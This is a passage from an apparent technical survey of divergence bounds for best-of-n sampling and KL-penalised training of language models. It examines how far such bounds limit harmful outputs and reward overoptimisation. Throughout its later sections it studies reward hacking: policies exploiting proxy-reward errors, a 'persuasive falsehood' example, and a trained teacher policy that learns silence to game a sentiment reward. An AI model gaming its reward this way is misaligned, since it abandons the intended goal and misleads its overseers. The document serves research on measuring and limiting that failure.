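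Another test used Gemma 9B, a language model from Google, on four prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. For prompts with predictable answers, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already loose at around n = 20. The new estimate was close to a tighter proven bound, which uses the probability of the highest-scoring response.

Published curves of reward against divergence that use the formula therefore make best-of-n look less efficient than it is. This error is safe for someone who wants to limit divergence, because the formula overstates it.

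### Bounds for other divergences

Mroueh's reduction works for any measure that satisfies the data processing inequality. The table lists his upper bounds and evaluates them for three values of n.

| Measure | Upper bound | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) − (1/n)^(n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| KL(π‖π_ref) | log n − (n−1)/n | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.62 |
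| Rényi, order α | 1/(α−1) · log[n^α / (α(n−1)+1)] | 0.83 (α = 2) | 2.11 (α = 2) | 3.92 (α = 2) |
| Rényi, α → ∞ | log n | 1.39 | 2.77 | 4.61 |
| Chi-squared | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 1.29 | 7.26 | 49.3 |
| KL(π_ref‖π) | n − 1 − log n | 1.61 | 12.2 | 94.4 |

Choosing n bounds every measure in the table, but the bounds grow at very different rates. The bound on KL(π‖π_ref) grows as log n, while the chi-squared bound grows roughly as n/2. KL(π_ref‖π) grows fastest because best-of-n almost never returns the low-scoring responses that the reference model often produces.

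### How much reward best-of-n gains

Substituting the KL bound into the square-root law limits the gain in average reward from best-of-n:

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √(2σ² · (log n − (n−1)/n))

At n = 16, the limit on the gain in average reward is 1.92σ. If the reward is normally distributed under the reference model, the highest of 16 draws averages 1.77σ above the mean, or 92% of the limit. At n = 1,000, the gain is 3.24σ and the limit is 3.44σ. The tilted policy reaches the limit exactly for normal rewards, so best-of-n comes close to the best possible result in this case.

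Best-of-n sampling does less well when the best responses score far above the rest. For an exponentially distributed reward with mean 1, best-of-16 raises the average by 2.38, while a tilted policy with the same divergence raises it by 3.29. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so increasing the top score does not make it return the top response more often.

The shortfall is much larger in the three-response example. Best-of-16 returns the responses with probabilities 0.185, 0.799 and 0.016, which gives a divergence of 1.42 nats and an average reward of 0.88. A tilted policy with the same divergence has an average reward of 1.59, because it returns the third response 28% of the time. Best-of-16 can return that response only if it appears among the 16 draws, and usually it doesn't.

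Best-of-n uses only the ranks of responses, so the win rate is a fairer measure of it. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats a fresh response from the reference model with probability at most n/(n+1), counting a tie as half a win. The bound holds because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best. At n = 16, it is 94%.

Rewind-and-repeat is an alternative to best-of-n that keeps drawing until a response reaches a chosen reward threshold. If a response from the reference model passes with probability w, the divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. At a divergence of 1.84 nats, the win rate is 92%, slightly below that of best-of-16. The developer must also estimate w to know the divergence, and cannot know in advance how many draws a prompt will need.

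### When best-of-n matches the tilted policy

Best-of-n was almost on the measured frontier in the experiments on summarisation and safety described above. Yang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on a much simplified language model. Each response has m tokens, the model draws every token independently from the same distribution, and the reward is the sum of the tokens' scores. They set n = exp(mδ), so best-of-n and the tilted policy both have a divergence budget of δ nats per token. As m grows, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy, divided by m, approaches zero.

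Under these assumptions, the reward depends only on how often each token appears. A mix of tokens d nats per token from the reference distribution appears with probability roughly exp(−md). A sample of exp(mδ) draws should therefore include mixes up to about δ nats away, and best-of-n selects the one with the highest reward. Optimizing the constrained objective leads to essentially the same mix.

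The theorem concerns divergence per token, so the total divergence between the two policies need not vanish. The theorem also requires an enormous number of draws for long responses. For a 500-token response, n is about 22,000 at 0.02 nats per token and about 5 × 10²¹ at 0.1 nats per token.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens. This is closer to how language models work, but the reward must still be a sum of local scores. A repetition penalty fits that form better than a reward model that judges a whole answer.

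They also identify when best-of-n and the tilted policy are identical, for single draws that never tie. The tilted policy's likelihood ratio is proportional to exp(r/λ), and best-of-n's is n·u^(n−1). These agree only if r equals λ(n−1)·log u plus a constant, so the reward must be a fixed maximum minus an exponentially distributed amount. With such a reward, best-of-n is exactly on the frontier for every n, whereas it usually falls slightly short.

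For short responses and other rewards, the evidence is mainly numerical. Yang and colleagues tested random distributions and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-n was always within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, it was within 0.5 nats. The distance is 0.88 nats in the three-response example, so a rare response with an unusually high reward can produce a larger gap than the random trials did.

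Mroueh proves a bound on this distance for bounded rewards and finite n. For the three-response example at n = 16, the bound is about 2,800 nats, which is too large to be useful in practice.

### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n also draws n responses from the reference model, but it chooses among them at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ). As λ approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n. As λ becomes very large, it chooses uniformly among the draws, which is the same as sampling from the reference model. With λ fixed, its output distribution approaches the tilted policy as n increases.

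Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that, if all rewards lie between 0 and R,

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ log[ n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−R/λ)) ]

This limit can also be computed before sampling, since it needs only n, λ and R, but it can be very loose. In the three-response example with λ = 1 and n = 16, it allows a divergence of 2.68 nats. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that soft best-of-n is never further from the reference model than the tilted policy with the same λ, which is 0.49 nats away in this example.

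Phan and colleagues also give an upper bound that developers can estimate from samples, without knowing R. Developers draw n responses, compute the selection probabilities w₁, …, w_n and take the sum of w_i · log(n·w_i). The average of this sum over many sets of draws is at least the divergence of soft best-of-n, and exceeds the tilted policy's divergence by less than log 2. In their simulations, averaging over 16 sets was enough for a reliable upper bound.

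Aminian and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the difference between the highest possible average true reward and the one that soft best-of-n earns when it selects with a proxy reward. Let C* be one divided by the reference model's probability of producing a response with the highest true reward, and let C be the same quantity for the proxy reward. If both rewards lie between 0 and R and the proxy reaches R, then

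regret ≤ √e · (√C + √C*) + 2R · √(½ · log(1 + (C−1)/n)) + λ · log C*

Here e is an average of the proxy's squared error that gives extra weight to large errors, and this extra weight grows as λ falls. For ordinary best-of-n, e is the largest squared error on any response and the last term disappears. Raising λ therefore reduces the effect of the proxy's worst errors but adds a penalty for choosing less decisively. Ordinary best-of-n gives a smaller bound when the proxy is accurate, but some softening can give a smaller bound when the proxy has large errors on a few responses.

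The bound is hard to use as a guarantee because C and C* are large whenever the best responses are rare. In the three-response example, both equal 1,000 if the proxy is perfect. Regret in that example cannot exceed 5, but the bound is 14.4 for best-of-16 and falls below 5 only when n exceeds about 1,540. If the proxy were wrong by 0.1 on one response, the bound's first term alone would be 6.3.

An experiment by Aminian and colleagues gives more direct evidence for softening. They used OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, to generate responses to prompts from AttaQ, a dataset designed to expose safety weaknesses. They selected responses with either a strong or a weak reward model and treated another language model's judgement as the true reward. With the weak reward model, performance fell at large n, and soft best-of-n made the drop smaller. The best λ depends on the size of the reward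 model's errors, which a developer would have to measure separately.

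## From a divergence bound to the probability of a harmful output

Best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely, so the probability of a harmful response can rise from one in a million to at most 16 in a million. A developer who trains a policy by reinforcement learning usually has no such limit on the likelihood ratio and has only an estimate of the KL divergence. The KL divergence also limits the probability of harm, but much more weakly.

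### The binary-event inequality

Fix a prompt and a harmful event, with probability p under the reference model and q under the aligned policy. Suppose we replace every response with a label, "harmful" or "not harmful". By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between the two distributions of labels cannot exceed the divergence between the two models:

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p))

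The right-hand side is zero when q = p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction. Any divergence budget therefore sets a largest possible q. No simple formula gives this value, but a computer can find it quickly by trying values of q.

Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, derive inequalities of this kind for many divergences. Their version for KL holds for every c > 0:

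q ≤ [ KL(π‖π_ref) + log(1 + p(e^c − 1)) ] / c

The best choice of c gives the same limit as the binary-event inequality. Setting c = log(1/p) gives a looser limit that is easy to calculate:

q ≤ (KL(π‖π_ref) + log 2) / log(1/p)

For p = 1 in a million and a budget of 5 nats, the limit on q is 5.69/13.82, or 41%. The limit depends on the reference probability p only through its logarithm, so even a very small p does not make the limit very small.

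The same inequality applies to desirable events. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies it to correct answers to mathematics problems, to show how far a policy must move from its reference to reach a given accuracy. For example, raising the share of correct answers from 1% to 90% requires a divergence of at least 3.8 nats. A divergence budget small enough to prevent a harmful behaviour from becoming common therefore also prevents this for any useful skill that is equally rare in the reference.

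### A policy that reaches the limit

The binary-event inequality is tight, meaning that some policy achieves equality. Multiplying the probability of every harmful response by q/p and the probability of every other response by (1−q)/(1−p) gives such a policy. The likelihood ratio then takes only two values, and the average of its logarithm under the new policy equals the right-hand side of the inequality.

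*ThinkSafe* (2026) decomposes the full KL divergence into the binary expression plus two nonnegative terms, which shows when a policy falls short of the limit. One term measures how much alignment changes the relative frequencies of the harmful responses, and the other does the same for the remaining responses. A policy that uses part of its divergence budget to change the style or length of harmless answers therefore has less left to raise the probability of a harmful one.

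The worst-case policy we constructed is a tilted policy, so it could be the optimum of ordinary KL-penalised training. This happens when all harmful responses earn the same bonus over all other responses, which share a single reward. With p = 1 in a million and a divergence of 1 nat, the bonus is 11.6λ.

### What a KL budget allows

The table gives the largest q for two values of p. The last column gives a limit based on total variation for p = 1 in a million.

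| KL budget (nats) | Largest q, p = 1 in a million | Largest q, p = 1 in a billion | Total-variation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% | 7.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 22% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% | 71% |
| 2 | 18% | 11% | none |
| 5 | 41% | 27% | none |
| 10 | 76% | 52% | none |
| 13.8 | 100% | 70% | none |

We can check the 1-nat figure by hand. With q = 0.0951, the harmful responses contribute 0.0951 × log 95,100 ≈ 1.090 nats and the others contribute 0.9049 × log 0.9049 ≈ −0.090, for a total of 1.000. The harmful event can therefore become about 95,000 times as likely at 1 nat, and nearly 12,000 times as likely even at 0.1 nats.

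Raising an event's probability from p to 1 requires a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats, which is 13.8 for a one-in-a-million event. A KL bound larger than this doesn't limit the event's probability. If the event is a thousand times rarer, the required divergence increases by only 6.9 nats, and the largest probability q allowed by a 1-nat bound falls from 9.5% to 5.9%.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if very bad outcomes are unlikely under the base policy, a KL penalty ensures that they "remain very unlikely". The table supports this only for small budgets. Their experiments used budgets of 10 and 20 nats for a whole conversation, and 10 nats is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76%.

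The total-variation limit comes from Pinsker's inequality:

q ≤ p + √(KL(π‖π_ref)/2)

The square-root term does not depend on p, so the limit is about the same for a one-in-a-million event as for an impossible one. That term reaches 100% at 2 nats. At 5 nats, the exponential inequality introduced alongside Pinsker's still limits the probability, but only to 99.7%.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) proves an additive bound of this kind for its method. The rate of harmful responses stays below the sum of the reference model's rate, √(2 · KL), and the rate at which a separate safety classifier misses harmful text. KL is the divergence over whole responses, averaged across prompts. The square-root term is twice as large as Pinsker's, so the bound is at least 1, and therefore uninformative, once the divergence reaches half a nat.

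### Stronger limits from chi-squared and the largest ratio

The probability of harm under the aligned policy is an average under the reference model. Write L for the likelihood ratio and let 1_H equal 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Then q = E_ref[1_H · L]. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the square root of the product of the average squares:

q ≤ √( E_ref[1_H²] · E_ref[L²] ) = √( p · (1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)) )

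The last step holds because 1_H² = 1_H, whose average is p, and the average squared ratio is 1 + χ². *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) gives this proof. Liu and colleagues list a slightly sharper bound, q ≤ p + √(p(1−p)χ²), which the two-ratio policy constructed above meets exactly.

If no likelihood ratio exceeds a cap M, then each harmful response is at most M times as likely as before. Adding up the harmful responses gives

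q ≤ M · p

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses this argument to limit copying. It compares a model with a "safe" model trained without a particular copyrighted work, and the harmful event is an output substantially similar to that work.

A lemma in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) covers both conversions, along with every Rényi order above 1. In the notation used here, it states that

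q ≤ [ p · exp(D_α(π‖π_ref)) ]^((α−1)/α)

At α = 2 this is the chi-squared limit, and as α goes to infinity it becomes the ratio limit. The exponent determines how much a small p lowers the limit. For chi-squared it is ½, so making p 100 times smaller lowers the limit by a factor of 10, while for the ratio cap it is 1 and the limit falls in proportion to p. As α approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero and the formula gives no information, which is why KL needs the separate binary-event inequality.

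### The comparison for best-of-100

Best-of-n is a convenient test because the bounds derived earlier cover all of its divergences, including the cap of n on its likelihood ratio. For n = 100 and a harmful event with p = 1 in a million, the limits are as follows:

| Information used | Value for best-of-100 | Largest q |
|---|---|---|
| KL with Pinsker's inequality | 3.62 nats | none |
| KL with the binary-event inequality | 3.62 nats | 31% |
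| Chi-squared divergence | 49.3 | 0.7% |
| Rényi divergence of order 10 | 4.35 nats | 0.02% |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 100 | 0.01% |

All five rows describe the same policy, best-of-100. A different policy with the same divergence of 3.62 nats has a 31% chance of harm. KL alone cannot distinguish the two because it doesn't show how the divergence is spread over responses.

Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, find the exact worst case for best-of-n. It occurs when the harmful responses are also the ones with the highest rewards. Best-of-n then returns a harmful response unless all n draws miss the event, so

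q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 1 in a million and n = 100, the exact limit is just under 0.01%, almost the same as the ratio limit. The difference matters for more common events. With p = 5%, the ratio limit is 500%, which gives no information, while the exact limit is 99.4%. Best-of-100 could therefore make an event with a reference probability of 5% almost certain, if the reward favours it.

Kulynych and Asoodeh compare their bound with the additive bounds from KL. At n = 10, theirs is 83 percentage points tighter for events whose reference probability is close to 0 or 1. Part of this improvement comes from their baseline, which uses Pinsker's inequality and the similar exponential inequality. Both are weaker than the binary-event inequality for rare events.

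### When the log ratio is predictable

A KL budget becomes much more useful if we also know that the log ratio rarely strays far from its average. Vyas and colleagues prove a limit for this case. Suppose that, for responses drawn from the aligned policy, the log ratio lies within a fraction ε of the KL divergence except with probability δ. In nats, their result is

q ≤ p · exp((1 + ε) · KL(π‖π_ref)) + δ

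The proof divides the harmful responses into two groups. The total probability is at most p · exp((1 + ε) · KL) for those with ordinary ratios and at most δ for those with unusually large ratios. With a KL of 5 nats, ε = 0.2 and δ = 1 in 10,000, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to at most 0.05%. Without the extra assumption, the limit is 41%.

The two-ratio policy shows why the assumption is necessary. When its divergence is 1 nat, its log ratio is about 11.5 for 9.5% of its responses and −0.1 for the rest. The average of 1 is not typical of either group, and δ is at least 9.5% for any useful ε.

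*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) found a similar difference between knowing a distribution's variance and knowing its tail. The paper studies how a small change in a model's parameters affects the probability of a rare event. The score is the rate at which an outcome's log-probability changes as a parameter changes. A standard bound uses only the score's variance and allows the proportional rate of change of the event's probability, p, to reach about 1/√p standard deviations of the score. For a one-in-a-million event, that is 1,000 standard deviations, and Dupuis and colleagues consider such a bound useless for rare events.

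The replacement uses an exponential average of the score. If the score is normally distributed, the limit becomes √(2 log(1/p)) standard deviations, or about 5.3 when p is one in a million. The chi-squared conversion has the same weakness as the variance bound, because a chi-squared divergence of 1 still allows a one-in-a-million event to become about a thousand times as likely.

### Impossible events and harm already in the reference

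If the KL divergence is finite, an event with p = 0 also has q = 0. Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer KL to total variation, since a total-variation limit of 0.05 allows a policy to produce a previously impossible response 5% of the time. They also prove that when a policy maximises reward under a total-variation constraint, only the reward-maximising actions become more likely. If the reward is wrong, those may be the actions the developer wanted to avoid.

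A KL bound gives much less protection against events that are nearly impossible under the safe model than against impossible ones. Vyas and colleagues expect the safe model's probability of reproducing a work by accident to shrink exponentially with the work's length. Suppose that probability is exp(−500), or about 1 in 10²¹⁷. A KL budget of 5 nats still allows the aligned model to produce the work about 1% of the time. A likelihood-ratio cap of e⁵, or about 148, would keep the probability negligible.

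Every limit so far is relative to the reference model, and none guarantees that the aligned policy is safer than that model. If the reference model is harmful 5% of the time, a policy with zero divergence from it is also harmful 5% of the time. Determining whether the reference model is trustworthy is a separate problem, and it is especially difficult when the model has only learned to imitate a trusted source.

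Removing the harm would cost very little divergence. Suppose a developer could recognise every harmful response and redraw until a harmless one appeared. This sets q to zero and multiplies the probability of every harmless response by 1/(1−p), so

KL(π‖π_ref) = −log(1 − p)

If the reference model produces harmful outputs with probability p = 5%, removing them all requires a divergence of just 0.051 nats. If it is harmful half the time, removing them requires 0.69 nats. The same 0.051 nats could instead raise the probability of harm from 5% to 13%. A developer who knows only that the policy's divergence is at most 0.051 nats therefore cannot tell whether harm disappeared, stayed the same or more than doubled. Removing harm is hard because harmful outputs are hard to recognise, and a divergence bound does not help to recognise them.

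KL-penalised training does not remove harm completely either. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the optimal policy for the penalised objective still produces bad outputs with some probability if the original model does. Lowering that probability further would worsen the objective. If every harmful response scores d below every harmless one, and rewards are otherwise equal, the tilted policy's odds of harm are the original model's odds multiplied by exp(−d/λ). If the original probability of harm is 5%, a gap of d = λ reduces it to 1.9% and a gap of 3λ reduces it to 0.26%.

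The limit also depends on the choice of event and prompt. Vyas and colleagues describe a user who pastes a copyrighted text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. The safe model would print it too, so p is close to 1 and the limit does not prevent the copying. They consider this reasonable because the user already had the text. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) makes a stronger criticism, proving that a model can satisfy their definition, with a cap on the likelihood ratio, and still enable verbatim copying.

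### What training is likely to do

The largest q in the table is the worst case a budget permits. A policy reaches it only by using the whole budget to make the harmful event more likely, and most rewards would lead a policy to use much of the budget on other changes.

If the reward is independent of whether a response is harmful, neither tilting nor best-of-n changes the probability of harm, so q = p at any budget. Suppose instead that rewards are normally distributed under the reference model and that harmful responses score s standard deviations above the others on average, with the same spread. As long as harmful responses stay rare, tilting multiplies their probability by about exp(s · √(2KL)). At 5 nats, this factor is 24 for s = 1 and 558 for s = 2. A one-in-a-million probability would rise to 0.002% or 0.06%, far below the 41% that the bound permits.

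These increases are still large, and the calculation assumes that no group of harmful responses scores much higher than the rest. Optimisation tends to find such groups when they exist. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that this type of KL penalty can stay small even when a policy abandons other valid outputs and collapses onto a few "shortcut" behaviours, as long as the reference model already produces those behaviours. Raising the penalty coefficient to 1.0 suppressed the instability in training, but it also limited useful exploration, and progress stalled.

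Experiments by Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can concentrate its divergence in a small part of a conversation. They trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. Mixtral, an open-weight model, was both the reference policy and the student. With a divergence budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies then earned a neutral score. With 10 nats, it moved toward the same behavior with moderate success. In both cases, most of the divergence came from the first few replies, and once the silence had begun, continuing it added little.

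A divergence budget of ten nats is enough to make any behaviour certain if its probability under the reference policy is at least 1 in 22,026. The experiment shows that a reward can lead a policy to use most of its budget on a strange behaviour, even if the reward does not favour that behaviour for its own sake. The behaviour here was silence, which is a mild failure, and the experiment does not show that policies usually find dangerous behaviour.

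Training can also produce a much safer model than a theorem guarantees. *Shape it Up!* tested its method by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model on entirely harmful examples. The method imitates text that a safety classifier labels safe and applies a KL penalty towards the original model where the classifier detects harm. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, another language model judged 72% of the resulting model's responses safe, compared with 5% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is direct evidence of safer behaviour on those requests. The theorem alone would allow any rate of harm once the divergence passed half a nat.

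### Why a loose limit can still be useful

A divergence bound applies to every event of a given rarity, including harms that nobody has thought to test for. Dupuis and colleagues make a similar case for their bounds, which don't require a separate rare-event simulation for each event. Such bounds are less accurate than a direct estimate, but they can show which changes are too small to need one.

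These bounds are most informative when the divergence is very small and the event isn't extremely rare. If an audit finds that 1% of the reference model's responses are harmful, a policy within 0.01 nats of it can produce harmful responses at most 2.7% of the time, compared with a limit of 8.1% from the total-variation bound. A developer making a minor change to a model might accept 2.7% without a new audit, but the same reasoning would be useless for a policy 5 or 10 nats from the reference model.

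The inequality also gives a lower bound on the divergence when the rates of harm are known. If testers find harm in 10% of responses to a prompt and the reference rate is one in a million, the KL divergence for that prompt must be at least 1.06 nats. If the developer's estimate is 0.2 nats, then the estimate, the reference rate or the test is wrong.

Kulynych and Asoodeh propose using the width of a limit to decide when to repeat a safety audit. They sample responses from the original model, calculate each one's likelihood ratio (changed model to original), and sort them from the largest ratio to the smallest. The worst event of probability p consists of the responses at the top of this list, up to a total probability of p under the original model. Their total probability under the changed model is the largest possible q for that pair of models, which is usually much lower than the largest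 q over all pairs with the same KL divergence.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using three sets of harmful requests. When they only changed the software used to generate responses, the limits stayed fairly narrow. On one set, StrongREJECT, the limits were within 5 percentage points of the original compliance rate. Storing the model's parameters at lower precision gave much wider limits. In one of those cases, the measured rate came close to the lower limit, so the width reflected a real change in behaviour.

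The method estimates its limits from samples, so it needs many samples to certify limits on very rare events. Kulynych and Asoodeh prove that the error shrinks as 1/√n for n samples but grows in proportion to the largest likelihood ratio. Their benchmarks contained 100 to 200 requests each, which is enough to detect a shift of several percentage points but far too few to assess a one-in-a-million harm. Limits for such rare events have to come from how the policy is built, for example by capping the likelihood ratio when the model generates a response.

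## What happens when the optimised reward differs from the intended one

Developers optimise a proxy reward because people cannot judge every response during training. As optimisation continues, the policy shifts towards responses that the proxy overrates, and the true reward can fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. A divergence budget limits how far the policy can shift, but the drop in true reward also depends on where the proxy is wrong and by how much.

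### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a six-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

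With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), the gold scores closely followed two curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method, the proxy's size and the amount of training data. For best-of-n, the gold score at first rises in proportion to √KL, as in the square-root law, and β determines how soon it starts to fall. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For example, if the score peaks at 2 nats, then at 8 nats best-of-n is no better than the reference model. For reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak.

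Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of divergence. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined less. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence.

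Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both while the gold score rose and while it fell, so the same KL budget allows different amounts of overoptimisation under the two methods. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early would, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

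Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus noise, and the gold score and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The gold score then rises, on average, by half of any gain in proxy score, so further optimisation still helps.

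*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model.

### Transferring the square-root law to the true reward

Mroueh proves two theorems that extend the square-root law from the proxy reward r to the true reward r*. The theorem for best-of-n assumes that the two rewards differ by at most ε on every response. Replacing one reward with the other then changes the gain by at most 2ε times the total variation. If TV_n is the total-variation bound for best-of-n given earlier,

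E_π[r*] − E_ref[r*] ≤ √(2σ² · (log n − (n−1)/n)) + 2ε · TV_n

This is an upper limit on the gain, but a developer worried about overoptimisation needs a lower one. The same argument provides it:

E_π[r*] − E_ref[r*] ≥ E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − 2ε · TV_n

If the proxy reward is normally distributed with σ = 1 and ε is 0.5, best-of-n sampling with n = 16 raises the proxy reward by 1.77 and the true reward by at least 0.99. At n = 1,000, the true reward rises by at least 2.25. Increasing n never lowers the average proxy reward, so the true reward cannot fall more than 2ε below an earlier level. A large fall in the true reward therefore means the proxy is badly wrong about some responses.

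The upper limit on the gain can be loose because ε must cover every response, including those the reference model almost never produces. In the three-response example, the persuasive falsehood has a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −5, so ε is 10. The upper limit on the gain from best-of-16 is then about 18, although no response has a true reward above 1.

The other theorem concerns the tilted policy. Write π_r for the policy tilted by the proxy and π_r* for the policy tilted by the true reward, with the same λ. At π_r, the penalised objective for the proxy equals λ log Z, and the one for the true reward is at most λ log Z*. Subtracting gives

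E_{π_r}[r*] ≤ E_{π_r}[r] − λ log E_{π_r*}[exp((r − r*)/λ)]

The last term measures how much the proxy overrates the responses that π_r* produces. Mroueh subtracts the average overrating under the reference model and assumes that the remainder is at least δ · KL(π_r*‖π_ref) for some δ > 0. In other words, overestimation must grow with distance from the reference model. With a sub-Gaussian proxy reward, the result is

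E_{π_r}[r*] − E_ref[r*] ≤ √(2σ² · KL(π_r‖π_ref)) − δ · KL(π_r*‖π_ref)

If both divergences equalled d², the right-hand side would be d(√2·σ − δd), which is the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, with α = √2·σ and β = δ. Mroueh says the theorem explains the fall in the gold score, but the falling term comes directly from the assumption that overestimation grows with distance. The proof gives no reason for that growth and no way to predict δ, so the theorem mostly restates the observed fall.

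The assumption also concerns π_r*, a policy that nobody trains. In the three-response example at λ = 1, that policy almost never returns the false response, so the overestimation term is only 0.11. The inequality allows the average true reward to rise by 0.55, but that reward falls by 0.45.

### How the effect of an error grows as λ falls

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact expression for the loss. Let e = r − r* be the proxy's error on a response, and let w* = exp(r*/λ)/Z* be the likelihood ratio of the policy tilted by the true reward. Tilting by the proxy multiplies each of these ratios by exp(e/λ) and then rescales them so that the probabilities sum to one. The loss in average true reward is therefore

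E_{π_r*}[r*] − E_{π_r}[r*] = Cov_ref( r*, w* · [ 1 − exp(e/λ) / E_{π_r*}[exp(e/λ)] ] )

Halving λ squares the factor exp(e/λ). In the three-response example, the error is 10 on the falsehood and 0 on the other responses, and the results are as follows:

| λ | KL of proxy-tilted policy (nats) | Factor on the falsehood, exp(10/λ) | True reward, tilting by r* | True reward, tilting by the proxy | Loss |
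|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.005 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 148 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 22,026 | 0.23 | −0.36 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 6.21 | 485 million | 0.45 | −4.62 | 5.07 |

The reference model's average true reward is 0.09. Tilting by the proxy raises it slightly at λ = 4, but the improvement has almost disappeared by λ = 2. This simple example reproduces the rise and fall, with the peak at about 0.01 nats.

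The loss levels off once the overrated response has nearly all the probability. Here it cannot exceed 6, the difference between the best and worst true rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/λ, which is true of the factor exp(e/λ) but not of the loss itself. An error that is the same for every response causes no loss, because the rescaling cancels it.

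They also prove that the loss is at most the product of a constant C_λ, the standard deviation of the true reward and the root-mean-square error of the proxy, with the last two measured under the reference model. This bound can be large even when the proxy's average error is small, because C_λ can be as large as exp(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest absolute reward. In the example, the root-mean-square error is only 0.32, but with this value of C_λ the bound is about 8 at λ = 2 and about 2,400 at λ = 1. Neither figure is informative, since the loss cannot exceed 6.

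More practically, the exact expression can help a developer choose between candidate proxies without training a policy. The developer scores some reference samples with a trusted but expensive judge, then estimates the true reward that each proxy would produce. Like the frontier estimates, these can be badly wrong if the sample misses a rare response that the proxy overrates.

### Averaging several reward models

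Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models and more data reduce overoptimisation, but both are expensive. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of gold-model experiment and found that a cheaper approach, combining several reward models, also reduced overoptimisation.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain when averaging reward models should work. Suppose a developer trains k reward models independently by the same random procedure and averages their scores. As k grows, the average approaches the procedure's mean score over infinitely many runs. The true reward of the resulting tilted policy approaches that of a policy tilted by this mean, with an expected error that shrinks as 1/√k. If the mean equals the true reward, the loss disappears as k grows.

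Averaging models does not remove the errors they share. Suppose 8 points of the 10-point error on the falsehood appear in every training run and the other 2 are specific to one model. A very large ensemble lowers the falsehood's score from 5 to 3. At λ = 1, the average true reward is then 0.14, better than the reference model's 0.09. At λ = 0.5, it is −0.63, much better than a single model's −4.62 but still far below the reference. The ensemble lets the developer optimise further before the true reward falls sharply, but the shared error still determines the result when λ is small.

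The reward models in an ensemble are likely to share errors, because developers often fine-tune them from the same base model or train them on the same human judgements. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a high score is correct. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no ensemble experiments themselves, but they cite earlier ones by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

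### When more sampling must lower the true reward

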